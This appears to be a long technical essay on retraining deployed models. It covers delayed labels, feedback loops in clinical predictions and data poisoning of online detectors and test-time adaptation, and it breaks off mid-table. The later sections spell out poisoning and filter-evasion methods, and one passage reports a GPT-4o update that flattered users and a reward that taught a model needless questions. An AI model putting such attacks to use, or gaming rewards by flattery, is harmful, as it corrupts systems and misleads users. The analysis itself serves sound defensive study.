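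The number of new cases needed depends on how much has to be relearned. Suppose a patient group's risk jumps from 10% to 15%. The old estimate now has a squared error of $0.05^2=0.0025$. The average of $m$ new outcomes has an expected squared error of $0.15\times0.85/m$, which is lower than the old estimate's once $m$ exceeds 51. A hospital that sees five such patients a day would collect that many cases in about ten days. A regression with 20 adjustable numbers needs very roughly 20 times as many cases, which would take nearly seven months. After a sudden change, an operator can often correct the overall level of risk long before it has enough data to retrain the whole model.

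Outcomes can also be missing when they are most needed. Butler and colleagues point out that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own in the international ICD-10 system until April 2020. Hospitals had recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. A model retrained nightly during those weeks would have learned from labels that did not distinguish the new disease from old ones.

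An averaging window tuned to slow drift keeps a model's error high after an abrupt change because it still includes older observations. If the quantity jumps by 1 and the model averages the last 2,700 observations, the average still has 90% of the error after 270 new ones. Its squared error is 0.81, against about 0.004 for an average of the 270 new observations alone. *Online Learning for Autoregressive Multilayer Stochastic Block Models under Stationarity and Non-Stationarity* (2026) describes a method for tracking networks that shortens its window after an abrupt change and lengthens it again in quiet periods. The method can shorten the window only once there are enough new observations to distinguish the change from noise.

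### How long revalidation takes

In software, training, testing and releasing a model can take as little as five hours, as it does at Cursor, though most other language-model companies have released a new named model only every few months.

At CMS, Barbone and colleagues see little need to update models while a single beam circulates, because conditions change only slightly. Larger changes, such as radiation damage or a loss of cooling, appear between one filling of the collider and the next, and a little further training could correct for them. They would reserve complete retraining for the long stops at the end of the year.

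In medicine, collecting enough test cases usually takes far longer than retraining a model. Retraining the Perth children's model takes about five minutes on four specialised processors. In the example of the intensive-care alarm, an updated version passed its sensitivity test with 1,000 recorded episodes and failed with 200. A hospital that records 20 episodes a week would need 50 weeks to collect 1,000, and by then the average test case would be about six months old. Ten hospitals that pooled their records could collect them in five weeks. If the change falls outside an authorised plan, the regulator's review adds more time.

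The Perth figures give a rough idea of how much such delays would increase error. Suppose the hospital retrained its model weekly but needed three months to check each version. The newest training data in the model in use would be about 94 days old on average, about the same as under the half-yearly schedule with no checking. If age is what matters, the daily error would be about 3.5 beds instead of 2.6. A hospital could reasonably accept about one extra bed of error to have a tested model. A three-week check would add very little error, while a two-year check would remove much of the benefit of retraining.

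### Measuring a model's shelf life

No general rate of decay can settle the matter for a particular system, but its own records often can. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how different neural networks age, provides a suitable method. Researchers train a version on data up to each past date $i$ and measure its accuracy $M_{i,j}$ at every later date $j$. *Drift Happens* then averages all the results with the same gap $\ell$ between training and use:

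$$F(\ell)=\operatorname{mean}_i\,M_{i,i+\ell}.$$

A hospital could train a version of the model for the end of each past month, using only the outcomes its staff knew by then, and test it on every later month. It could then average the results by model age and plot them as a curve. Because the average covers many starting dates, one unusually difficult month has less influence on the curve. The hospital would then compare the performance of a new model with that of a model as old as revalidation would make it, to see how much performance is lost by testing before release.

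The hospital should choose a measure that reflects how it uses the estimates, such as bed error. It should also look at the worst months separately, because averaging over starting dates can hide a break that ruined every model trained before it. A few years of records may contain one such break or none, which is too few to predict the next.

Past records also may not show how quickly people would adapt to a new model. Criminals who faced last year's fraud detector learned to evade that detector, and they may learn to evade a new one at a different speed. A bank can learn more by running a frozen copy in shadow beside each updated version and comparing their errors on the same payments once the outcomes are known. If the frozen copy is still nearly as accurate when the next version has finished its tests, the bank has time to test every version in full. If the frozen copy is much less accurate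 by then, the bank needs faster tests, a smaller change that it can check sooner, or tighter limits on what the model decides.

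## Does experience in operation teach the right lesson?

A bank that compares a frozen fraud model with an updated one learns which is better only if its records of fraud are right. Retraining also depends on accurate records. If $Y$ is the outcome that matters and $\tilde Y$ is what the operator records, retraining brings a model closer to $P(\tilde Y\mid X)$, so recent data help only to the extent that this distribution matches $P(Y\mid X)$. The two can differ even without deliberate deception or faulty instruments.

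### Labels that arrive late

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that true labels are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment. Waiting for them makes the training data older, but training without them can bias the data in one direction.

If 1,000 of a million card payments are fraudulent and cardholders report 20% of frauds within a week, a system that trains after a week and treats every unreported payment as honest will label 200 frauds correctly and 800 as honest. It will learn from those 800 that fraud looks like honest spending, and it will estimate the fraud rate at 0.02% instead of 0.1%. Shorter update cycles make this worse, because cardholders have had less time to report recent frauds.

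The bank can wait for more reports, as the *SR-Fraud* experiment did. It can also divide the first week's reports by the share of frauds usually reported within a week, which gives the right answer here ($200/0.2=1{,}000$). But this assumes that new frauds are reported as quickly as old ones. If criminals switch to small charges that cardholders overlook, and only 5% are reported in the first week, the same 1,000 frauds would produce 50 reports and a corrected estimate of 250, so fraud would seem to have fallen by three quarters.

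### Outcomes the model never sees

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows with a small example how badly retraining on repayment records from past borrowers can go.

Every applicant in the example would repay. Nine in ten have the feature value $x=-1$, and the rest have $x=1$. The model has one weight $\theta$, which cannot be negative, and the lender accepts anyone whose score $\theta x$ is zero or more. With outcomes for all applicants, training would set $\theta=0$ and everyone would get a loan. But if the lender starts with any positive weight, it rejects the nine in ten and only sees repayment data from the rest. Retraining on that data raises $\theta$ to the highest value allowed. Every loan the lender makes is repaid, but the model now gives the rejected applicants even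 lower scores than before, although they would have repaid too.

The model in this example is too simple for its task. A more flexible one might leave its estimates for rejected applicants unchanged, but it would still have no data to correct them. Stripe has the same problem with the payments it blocks.

One remedy is to accept a small random share of the cases the model would reject. If a lender accepts 2% of them, it can count each accepted loan 50 times in training. The lender loses money on some of these loans, and the estimates are noisy because each outcome counts for so much.

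Valdrighi and colleagues propose a method that requires no extra loans. The lender sets a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying and trains its model against the worst case within that range. After one round of training, the result is within a bounded distance of what labels for every applicant would have produced. The bound loosens as the lender rejects more people or sets wider ranges. In a simulated lending market, the method closely matched retraining with every label. But setting a narrow range requires knowledge about rejected applicants that the lender's own records can't supply.

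### When approval stands in for quality

Developers of chatbots and other assistants often have no recorded outcome, so they use users' reactions instead. Suppose 60% of users approve of a correct but unwelcome answer and 70% approve of a pleasing but wrong one. With 100 ratings of each, chance could easily hide the difference. With 10,000 of each, training will reliably favour the wrong answer. More feedback reduces noise but does not correct a reward that measures the wrong thing. Cursor's reward for edits had this fault and taught Composer to ask needless questions. So did the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered users.

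Approval also comes only from people who keep using a system. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, discuss health apps that learn when to send prompts, and note that poorly delivered prompts can lead people to remove the app. Average approval can therefore rise because the least satisfied users have left.

### When treatment hides the risk

A successful medical model can make its own training data misleading. Suppose a hospital's model flags 1,000 patients, 400 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. The model correctly puts their risk at 40%, which is above the hospital's alarm threshold of 30%, so doctors treat them all. Treatment prevents half the deteriorations, so the records show only 200, a rate of 20%.

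A new version trained on these records estimates such patients' risk at 20%. This is below the threshold, so the alarm does not sound, treatment stops, and 400 of the next 1,000 patients deteriorate. If the hospital retrains again, the estimate returns to 40% and the cycle repeats.

| Round | Model's estimate | Treated? | Deteriorations recorded | Risk learned for next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
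| 1 | 40% | Yes | 200 | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | No | 400 | 40% |
| 3 | 40% | Yes | 200 | 20% |

Over many rounds, using the retrained model leads to an average of 300 deteriorations per 1,000 patients. Keeping the original model would have held the figure at 200. The records are accurate, but they describe patients under treatment, and the doctor needs to know what would happen without it.

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analyse this process in general by writing each new score as a function of the last one, $\rho_{e+1}=h(\rho_e)$. A higher score leads to more intervention and therefore fewer bad outcomes, so $h$ is decreasing and has a single fixed point. If the slope of $h$ at that point is $-1$ or steeper, the scores almost always end up alternating between two values.

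The scores settle if doctors have no threshold and treat more intensively as the score rises, so that treatment prevents a share of deteriorations equal to the score. Then $h(\rho)=0.4(1-\rho)$, and successive versions give 40%, 24%, 30.4% and 27.8%, approaching 28.6%. This final score correctly predicts what happens to patients whose doctors act on it, but it understates their risk without treatment by more than 11 percentage points. Liley and colleagues consider both the alternation and the settled score undesirable, and compare the error to ending influenza vaccination because a vaccinated population rarely falls ill.

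The developers of Scotland's SPARRA score, which is now used to estimate a person's risk of emergency hospital admission, have met this problem. According to *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, family doctors could already see version 3 when researchers developed version 4, so the doctors' responses may have altered the data.

### Predictions that make themselves true

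Feedback can also reinforce a model's prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that helps allocate ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine does the work of the lungs. Doctors do not offer it to patients whose estimated chance of survival is below 10%. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, a retrained model puts survival for this group at 0%. ECMO may have improved enough in the meantime to save some of these patients, but the records can't show this because none of them received it.

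In the sepsis-like example with the 30% threshold, a good model looks inaccurate because it works. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines the opposite case, in which models stay accurate after deployment but do harm. It also finds that worse discrimination can be a sign of benefit. Accuracy on operating records is therefore a poor guide to whether a model that influences treatment needs an update.

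### Simulations of retraining in hospitals

Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated these effects with records of 130,000 critical-care admissions in New York and Boston, as Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* describes. Their models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results:

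| Scenario | Loss |
|---|---|
| Hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | 9–39% of specificity |
| Hospital uses a kidney-injury model, then builds a mortality model | 8–15% of the mortality model's specificity |
| Hospital uses both models at once | Each lowers the other's effective accuracy by 1–28% |

A model that loses specificity wrongly flags more survivors. If its specificity fell by a fifth, from 80% to 64%, false alarms among 1,000 survivors would rise from 200 to 360.

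The second scenario matters even to hospitals that have never retrained a model. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some of the deaths that would have followed, so using a kidney injury model changes the data on which the hospital's next mortality model is trained and could make that model worse.

These are simulations, and the size of the losses depends on how often doctors act on a prediction and how well the treatment works. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) varied both in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. They took a published model and changed the records of some flagged but untreated patients to show a treatment. For some of those patients who had suffered the adverse outcome, they also removed the outcome from the record. The model's measured AUROC fell significantly as treatment became more common and more effective, although its predictions had not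 changed.

In further simulations, when the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was wrong by about 40% of its true value. A system like *SHERLOCK*, which starts retraining when measured performance falls by 5%, would respond to such a fall by replacing a working model.

The Perth hospital studies seem to contradict this. Williams and colleagues report that at the hospital for adults and children, retraining every six months raised the average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893. But they tested retraining on old records, and no doctor had acted on the predictions, so their results measure the benefit of retraining under drift alone. If a hospital opened beds because the model forecast more admissions, it might then admit more patients.

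### Whether repeated retraining settles

Perdomo and co-authors gave the general problem its name in 2020. Performative prediction is prediction in which the deployed model changes the data it is meant to predict. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of inputs and outcomes while a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. Repeated retraining then follows the rule

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(X,Y,\theta)\big].$$

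A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. As Valdrighi and colleagues restate the 2020 result, retraining converges to such a model if

$$\frac{\epsilon\beta}{\gamma}<1.$$

Here $\epsilon$ limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the parameters, $\beta$ limits how much the gradient of the loss changes when the data change, and $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this ratio is 0.5, five rounds remove at least about 97% of the distance.

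The condition requires people to respond gradually. An alarm threshold violates it because a tiny change in a score near 30% can change the treatment of 1,000 patients at once. The proof also assumes that the operator sees every outcome, but lenders do not.

A model can stop changing under retraining and still be unsafe. Suppose a model predicts that no transplant patients will survive, so doctors withhold ECMO and all of those patients die. The model then fits its data perfectly, so retraining leaves it unchanged, which makes it performatively stable.

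Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when the model's influence is strong. Suppose a video site predicts watch time and promotes the videos with the highest predictions. The average watch time for a video is $s+bf_t$, where $s$ reflects its own quality, $f_t$ is the current prediction and $b$ is the strength of the feedback. Retraining with a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions gives

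$$f_{t+1}=\frac{s+b f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

The predictions generally converge only if $|b|<1+\delta$. For a video with $s=10$ minutes and $b=1.2$, predictions that start from zero go to 10, 22 and 36.4 minutes and keep growing if there is no penalty. With a penalty of $\delta=1$, they settle at 12.5 minutes.

The penalty stops the runaway growth but leaves the predictions wrong. When the site predicts 12.5 minutes, people watch for $10+1.2\times12.5=25$ minutes. This may not matter to a site that only ranks videos, since every prediction is scaled by the same factor as long as $b$ is the same for all videos. If feedback is stronger for some videos, even the ranking can be wrong. A doctor who compares a predicted risk with a threshold would be misled even if $b$ were the same for every patient.

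### Learning from confidence alone

Test-time adaptation does without recorded outcomes. Methods such as Tent lower the entropy $H$ of the model's own predictions instead. For a choice between two classes, let $z$ be the model's score and $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$ the probability of the positive class. Each step then moves the score in the direction

$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial z}=z\,p(1-p).$$

Scores move further from zero. The effect is strongest for scores about 1.5 away from zero and weak when the model is already nearly certain.

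This can correct a real shift. Suppose a model's scores cluster around $-2$ for one class and $+2$ for the other, in equal numbers, and a new camera adds 1 to every score. The clusters move to $-1$ and $+3$, so some members of the lower class may now land above zero. If the system can adjust only an offset added to every score, the lower cluster pushes that offset down with a force of 0.197 and the upper one pushes it up with 0.136. The offset falls until the clusters are back at $-2$ and $+2$, which puts zero in the gap between the classes again without the system knowing which class any case belongs to.

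Now suppose the camera is unchanged but 80% of the inputs belong to the upper class. At the start, each case pushes the offset equally hard in either cluster, but the upper cluster has more cases, so the offset rises. The forces never balance, and eventually the lower cluster crosses zero and starts to push upwards too. The model then assigns every input to the upper class, with growing confidence, and gets 20% of them wrong.

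Researchers say a model has collapsed when it gives every input the same answer. Training a model to minimize entropy does not prevent this, because a collapsed model that is completely certain of its answer has zero entropy, the lowest possible value. An operator who monitored only entropy would see what looked like steady improvement. Collapse can happen on ordinary inputs when most of them belong to one class. For example, most patients screened for a rare disease are healthy, and one kind of object can fill a robot's view for minutes.

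*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested leading methods for adapting a model during use on long streams of images whose distortions changed gradually. All but one method, including some designed to resist collapse, eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. A simple method that periodically restored the model's original weights did as well as or better than the best earlier methods.

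A reset returns the system to a tested version but also discards useful adjustments. If a camera is permanently replaced and the model needs 50 batches of images to adjust, resetting every 1,000 batches brings the old errors back for 5% of the time, and resetting every 100 brings them back for half of it. But resetting every 1,000 batches won't prevent a collapse that happens after 500. A tested release that includes the correction is a better way to handle a permanent shift.

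### Finding out what would have happened

A hospital can get late labels by waiting, but it cannot observe an outcome that treatment prevented. To learn the untreated risk directly, it has to care for some patients without the model's help. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating needs current data from care given without the model.

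If the hospital with 1,000 flagged patients hides the scores of 100 chosen at random, and their doctors do not treat them, 40 of the 100 will deteriorate instead of 20. The hospital will learn that the untreated risk is 40%, give or take 10 percentage points. Narrowing that margin to 5 points would require about 370 untreated patients, 74 more of whom would deteriorate than with treatment. In practice the harm would be smaller, because doctors can still treat patients whose scores they can't see, but then the data would no longer measure the risk without treatment.

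Hiding 100 scores leads to 220 deteriorations per round, fewer than the average of 300 under naive retraining but more than the 200 under the original fixed model. The comparison group is therefore worth the 20 extra deteriorations only if the untreated risk may have changed. Ansari and colleagues add that withholding scores becomes harder to defend once doctors rely on them as standard care.

A hospital system can instead randomly assign whole wards or hospitals to use the model or not. Comparing the two groups also shows whether the model improves care, which can't be judged from its accuracy alone. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take several years, during which the model may become outdated.

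Causal correction tries to recover the missing outcomes by calculation. Ansari and colleagues derive a formula for the share of alerts that would have been right if nobody had acted on them:

$$P(D^{0}\mid A)=P(D\mid A)-\frac{CE}{P(A)}.$$

Here $D$ is recorded deterioration, $D^0$ is deterioration without the model, $A$ is an alert, and $CE$ is the change the model caused in the overall deterioration rate. Suppose the 1,000 flagged patients are among 10,000 in the hospital, and the model prevented 200 deteriorations. Then $CE=-200/10{,}000=-0.02$, and the corrected risk is $0.2+0.02/0.1=40\%$. This correction doesn't require withholding the score from any patient.

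The result depends on how accurately the hospital estimates the effect of treatment. If the hospital believed that treatment prevents a third of deteriorations instead of half, the same 200 recorded cases would imply a risk of 30%, which is the alarm threshold. The method also requires that no unrecorded factor influences both who gets treated and who deteriorates, which nobody can fully test. Simply adding treatment to the model as an ordinary input is unsafe because sicker patients get more treatment, so the model may learn that treatment raises risk.

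Hardt offers a way to estimate the feedback by comparing successive versions of the model. In the example without a threshold, the scores were 40%, 24% and 30.4%. Dividing the second change by the first gives the strength of the feedback, $6.4/(-16)=-0.4$. The untreated risk is then $24+0.4\times40=40\%$. This works only if nothing else changes between versions, but the usual reason for retraining is drift, which would distort the ratio.

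Keeping old data is much easier. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) discusses a feedback study in which retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent records alone. In the hospital example, combining the 400 deteriorations from before the model with the 200 from after it gives an estimated risk of 30%, compared with 20% from the new records alone. Another treated group of the same size would lower the estimate to about 27%, so old data delay the failure without preventing it. Keeping them also conflicts with the usual advice for drift, which is to stop relying on old data sooner. An operator facing both drift and feedback has to know how much of a change the model caused before choosing how much history to keep.

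Independent labels help when the correct answer can still be checked. For example, a second radiologist can reread an X-ray without seeing the model's answer. If the model is right about 90% of the time, measuring its accuracy to within 3 percentage points takes around 380 readings, or 32 hours at five minutes each. But no expert can observe how a treated patient would have done without treatment, so independent labels cannot replace a comparison group for models that guide treatment.

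### Testing a signal before learning from it

An operator can check a feedback signal before letting it change the model. The most direct way is to draw cases at random, including ones the model rejected or ignored, and compare the recorded signal with the best available answer for each. The check should report overall agreement and also list errors separately for the kinds of case where a mistake does the most harm. If the signal is right 95% of the time but nearly always wrong about slow-developing infections, training on it will teach the model to miss them.

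When people act on a model's predictions, the operator also has to find out whether those predictions change outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes intervention testing to detect this. A hospital could show doctors the score for a random half of patients near the alarm threshold, where doctors are least sure what to do, and compare outcomes between the two halves. If they differ, the hospital needs one of the corrections above before it retrains. A small trial that finds no difference may have missed one. The size of the effect is also worth measuring because, according to *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), the more a model changes its data, the harder it becomes to generalise from them.

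The operator can also test the feedback signal by ranking past versions of the model by that signal and again by independently checked results. If versions that earned more approval also gave more correct answers, that is some evidence that the signal is useful, though it may stop being useful once the model is heavily trained to increase it. For test-time adaptation, the operator can run an unadapted copy on the same inputs and compare both with a small labelled sample, because entropy can fall whether the model is correcting for a shift or collapsing.

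## Can outsiders corrupt what the model learns?

Misleading data can reach a model by accident, but a fraudster or spammer who profits from its mistakes can also supply them on purpose. Against a fixed model, a deceptive input affects only the decision on that input. If the model learns from what it receives, the same input can change later decisions about other people. (A language-model agent that keeps notes has a similar weakness, since outsiders may plant false ones.)

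### What the attacker controls and knows

The damage data poisoning can do depends on what share of the data the attacker supplies, what the attacker knows about the model, and whether anyone checks the data before the model learns from them. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) states these conditions precisely for a program that looks for unusual network traffic. In the paper, the attacker always knows the algorithm and its current state, and can send new data but can't alter stored data. The program learns from all the data it accepts, without further checks.

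Assuming that the attacker knows this much follows a rule from cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. Kloft and Laskov add that an attacker who can observe traffic to the protected application has roughly the same data as the detector, and can use it to build a close copy of the detector.

An attacker may want to change the model's decision on one chosen case, such as a particular fraudulent payment (a targeted attack), or to make the model worse for everybody (an indiscriminate attack). Targeted attacks can be harder to notice because average accuracy may barely change.

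### Dragging a moving average

Kloft and Laskov analyse a very simple detector. It keeps an average $c$ of past traffic, accepts any new point within a distance $r$ of that average, and raises an alarm for anything further away. After accepting a point $x$, it updates the average:

$$c' = c + \frac{1}{n}(x-c).$$

The number $n$ sets the length of the detector's memory. An attacker who wants a distant point accepted can send a series of points that the detector still classifies as normal. The best choice each time is the boundary point in the direction of the target, at distance $r$ from the average. Each such point moves the average by $r/n$ and the boundary moves with it, so the next point can lie slightly further out.

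If the detector starts with $n$ points and keeps that number constant, $i$ such points move the average by $i/n$ radii. If it never discards old points, each new one counts for less, and the shift is at most $\ln(1+i/n)$ radii. The table compares the two cases for $n=1{,}000$.

| Shift wanted | Points needed, constant memory | Points needed, no forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 radii | 180 | about 197 |
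| 1 radius | 1,000 | about 1,700 |
| 5 radii | 5,000 | about 147,000 |

Old data limit how far an attacker can move the average, but they also slow its adjustment when normal traffic changes. An attacker therefore needs fewer points to poison a detector that forgets quickly enough to follow drift. In the earlier drift example, the best memory was 2,700 observations under slow drift and 126 under fast drift. With a constant memory of either length, an attacker who supplied all the new data would need about that same number of points to move this detector by one radius.

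Never forgetting gives much less protection against small shifts, as the first row of the table shows. Small shifts matter because the real web attacks that Kloft and Laskov examined typically lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii beyond the boundary. To resist such attacks, a detector must already have learned from a large amount of data. If it had started from a million points, an attacker would need about 197,000 points to shift it by 0.18 radii.

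Choosing more carefully which data to forget does not stop attackers from corrupting the model. Kloft and Laskov tried removing the stored point most similar to each new one, which should preserve variety in the detector's memory. The attack still advanced in proportion to the number of points sent, and with high-dimensional data it advanced faster than against the simple average. In tests on recorded web traffic, with a memory of 250 requests and an attacker who supplied all the new data, the attacks succeeded after at most 35% as many requests as the memory held.

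### An attacker with a share of the traffic

Few attackers supply everything a model learns from. Suppose the attacker sends a share $\nu$ of the points and ordinary users send the rest. If the average has moved by $D$ radii, each attacking point pushes it forward by $1/n$, and each ordinary point pulls it back by $D/n$ on average. The expected movement per arrival is

$$\frac{\nu-(1-\nu)D}{n}.$$

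The two forces balance at $D=\nu/(1-\nu)$, and Kloft and Laskov prove that the expected shift never exceeds this value, however long the attack lasts. An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can move the average by about 0.05 radii. With 10% of the traffic the shift is about 0.11 radii, and with half of it the shift is one radius. Moving the average by 5 radii would take five sixths of the traffic.

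The length of the memory does not affect this limit, but it determines how quickly the attacker approaches it. If the attacker supplies 10% of the traffic and the memory is 1,000, the average moves halfway to the limit after about 770 arrivals. With a memory of 100,000, this takes about 77,000. A longer memory gives the operator more time to notice the attack, but only reducing the attacker's share of the traffic makes the eventual shift smaller.

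Kloft and Laskov tested the result on 2,950 web requests and 20 kinds of attack. They calculated that an attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For one attack with a calculated threshold of 15.2%, the simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. Supplying 5% of the requests to a very busy website could cost more than the attack would earn. On a small site, an attacker might need only a few hundred requests a day.

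The proof needs two assumptions that operators should examine. One is that the detector keeps accepting all ordinary traffic as its average moves. In practice, some ordinary requests would fall outside the shifted boundary, and the detector would stop learning from the points that pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov therefore limit false alarms. If the detector rejects too much ordinary traffic, it returns to a safe earlier state and stops learning for a time. With false alarms capped at 0.5%, an attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can shift the average by at most 0.058 radii, compared with 0.053 under the original assumption.

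The other assumption is that ordinary traffic stays centred where it began, which excludes the drift that online learning is meant to track. If ordinary traffic also drifts, it no longer pulls the average back to its starting point, and an operator who sees the average move cannot tell from that alone how much of the movement the attacker caused.

### Attacks on test-time adaptation

Neural networks that adapt to unlabelled inputs face the same threat, but their behaviour is too complicated to derive such an exact limit. Researchers have tested attacks on them in experiments, mostly using standard sets of small photographs distorted to imitate fog, blur and other changes in conditions.

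*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) reports attacks on four adaptation methods. The attacker knew which method the model used and had images similar to its training data, but could not see its parameters or its answers, and prepared the poisoned images on a substitute model. Against a model that used test-time training, 10 poisoned images reduced accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8%. When poisoned images made up a tenth of the input, accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points. None of the four defences tested stopped the attacks.

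The same experiments show why an operator might still want adaptation. One of the fixed networks recognised 93% of clear images but only 64.8% of images with heavy fog. After ten batches of foggy images, two of the adaptation methods raised the foggy-image figure to more than 80%. This gain was larger than the 6-point loss from the mixed attack and smaller than the 34-point loss from the concentrated one, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from different models.

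Some adaptation methods also let one user's input immediately affect another user's result. Networks often use batch normalisation, which rescales their internal signals using an average and a measure of spread. A fixed network uses values from training, but many adaptation methods recalculate them from each incoming batch. A few extreme inputs can then change the rescaling for every image in the batch.

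Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this weakness in *MedBN* with a very powerful attacker who knew the model, the defence, the other images in the batch and their correct labels. The attacker controlled 40 of the 200 images and tried to make the network give a chosen wrong answer for one of the other images. Against a method that only recalculated the averages, the attack succeeded 84% of the time. It succeeded 22% of the time with 10 malicious images and almost always with 80.

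Their defence replaces the average with the median, the middle value when all values are put in order. The values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have an average and a median of 3. If an attacker changes the 5 to 500, the average rises to 102 but the median stays at 3. Park and colleagues prove that a single malicious value can move an average by any amount, while the median stays within the range of the honest values as long as most values are honest.

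Using medians instead of averages prevented much of the harm, but not all of it. In the test with 40 malicious images, it cut the attack's success rate from 84% to 19%. An indiscriminate attack of the same size raised the error rate from about 15% to 31% with averages and 22% with medians.

### A more realistic attacker

Attackers can rarely see other customers' images before the model processes them. In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that assuming such access exaggerates the danger. They also object to attacks that submit all the poisoned inputs before any ordinary user arrives. The attacker in their study knows the model's original weights, as anyone would if the operator started from a public model, but not how those weights have changed since. The attacker's inputs arrive mixed with everyone else's, and the attacker sees only the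 answers to its own.

In the main experiments, half of all inputs were poisoned, a far larger share than most attackers could achieve. The table gives error rates on ordinary users' images, which came from one set of distorted photographs, with the poisoned batches spread evenly through the stream. The last column gives each method's error rate under whichever of the seven attacks damaged it most.

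| Method | Error without attack | Error under worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.8% | 43.8% |
| Tent | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% |

Tent, which makes the model more confident in its own predictions, became much worse than a model that never adapted. CoTTA and ROID barely changed. CoTTA predicts with a slowly changing average of recent versions of the model, and ROID keeps blending the adapted weights with the original ones. When the attacker concentrated the poison in a short period, CoTTA's error rate reached about 21% and ROID's about 20%, both still less than half that of the model that never adapted.

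The worst attack raised Tent's error rate to 39% when a tenth of the inputs were poisoned and to 62% when a fifth were. On these images, Tent therefore became worse than the fixed model somewhere between those two shares. An operator who can't estimate what share of the inputs an attacker might control can't tell whether Tent would do better or worse than the fixed model.

Tent also performed poorly without any attack, which left it little margin to withstand one. On a related set of images with 100 classes, it made errors on 60% of images, compared with 46% for the unadapted model.

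These results are a reason to be less alarmed about test-time adaptation in general, but they don't establish that CoTTA or ROID is secure. The attacks tried so far were weak against them, and somebody may design a stronger one. Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments cannot establish security, because an attacker looks for the worst possible case and an experiment samples only some cases. Their proof covers every strategy available to the attacker, but it applies to a much simpler model.

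### Microsoft's Tay

The best-known story of users corrupting a learning system is about Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours, users got it to post racist and other abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day. On 25 March, the company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users, who it said had exploited a vulnerability.

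Microsoft did not explain in its apology how its chatbot Tay learned or what the vulnerability was. Tay posted some of its worst messages because users told it to repeat what they wrote, which a chatbot with fixed weights could also do. Other messages may have come from stored conversations or from changes to the model. Tay is therefore weak evidence about the dangers of updating a model's weights, though it is good evidence that hostile users will quickly look for ways to misuse a public system that responds to them.

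### Probing a fixed model

Keeping a model fixed gives attackers time to try variations of an attack until one works. They can then reuse it until the developers release a new version. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a usable weakness, 10,000 attempts have a 63% chance of finding at least one.

Attackers can get past a spam filter more easily when they can test messages against it. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek added words typical of legitimate mail to spam that two types of filter had blocked. Without feedback from the filter, they needed up to 150 extra words to get half of the blocked messages through. When they could send test messages and see whether the filter blocked them, 30 words were enough.

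A filter that learns can close this kind of gap. Once users report the padded messages as spam, training on them makes the added words less effective. Learning can also make weaknesses harder to find. Su and colleagues point out that many standard attacks repeatedly query a static model to work out how it responds, which is impractical if the model changes with each query.

However, a changing model is not automatically safe from probing. Both Cong and colleagues and Su and colleagues prepared their attacks on substitute models, so they did not need to experiment repeatedly on the real one. An update will fix a weakness only if the new data teach the model about it.

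Attackers can corrupt a spam filter through the same reports that are used to repair it. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson et al., 2008) found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. Spam filtering therefore supports both sides, since senders can evade a fixed filter and can poison one that learns.

Frequent releases offer much of the benefit of continual learning while leaving time to inspect the data. Suppose a weakness lets through 1,000 fraudulent payments a day, attackers discover it at a random time between releases, and the next version closes it. With a release every 90 days, the weakness lasts 45 days on average and lets through 45,000 fraudulent payments. With daily releases, it lets through about 500. Updating every minute without inspection could prevent at most those 500, and would let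 poisoned data change the model immediately. That could be a bad tradeoff unless the attacks last only minutes.

### Defences and what they cost

Several simple safeguards work well together for methods like Tent. Su and colleagues added them one at a time and measured the error rate under two attacks of their own, again with half of the inputs poisoned. One used images that left the model uncertain, and the other used images that made it confidently wrong.

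| Safeguards on entropy minimisation | Uncertain images | Confidently wrong images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 54.1% |
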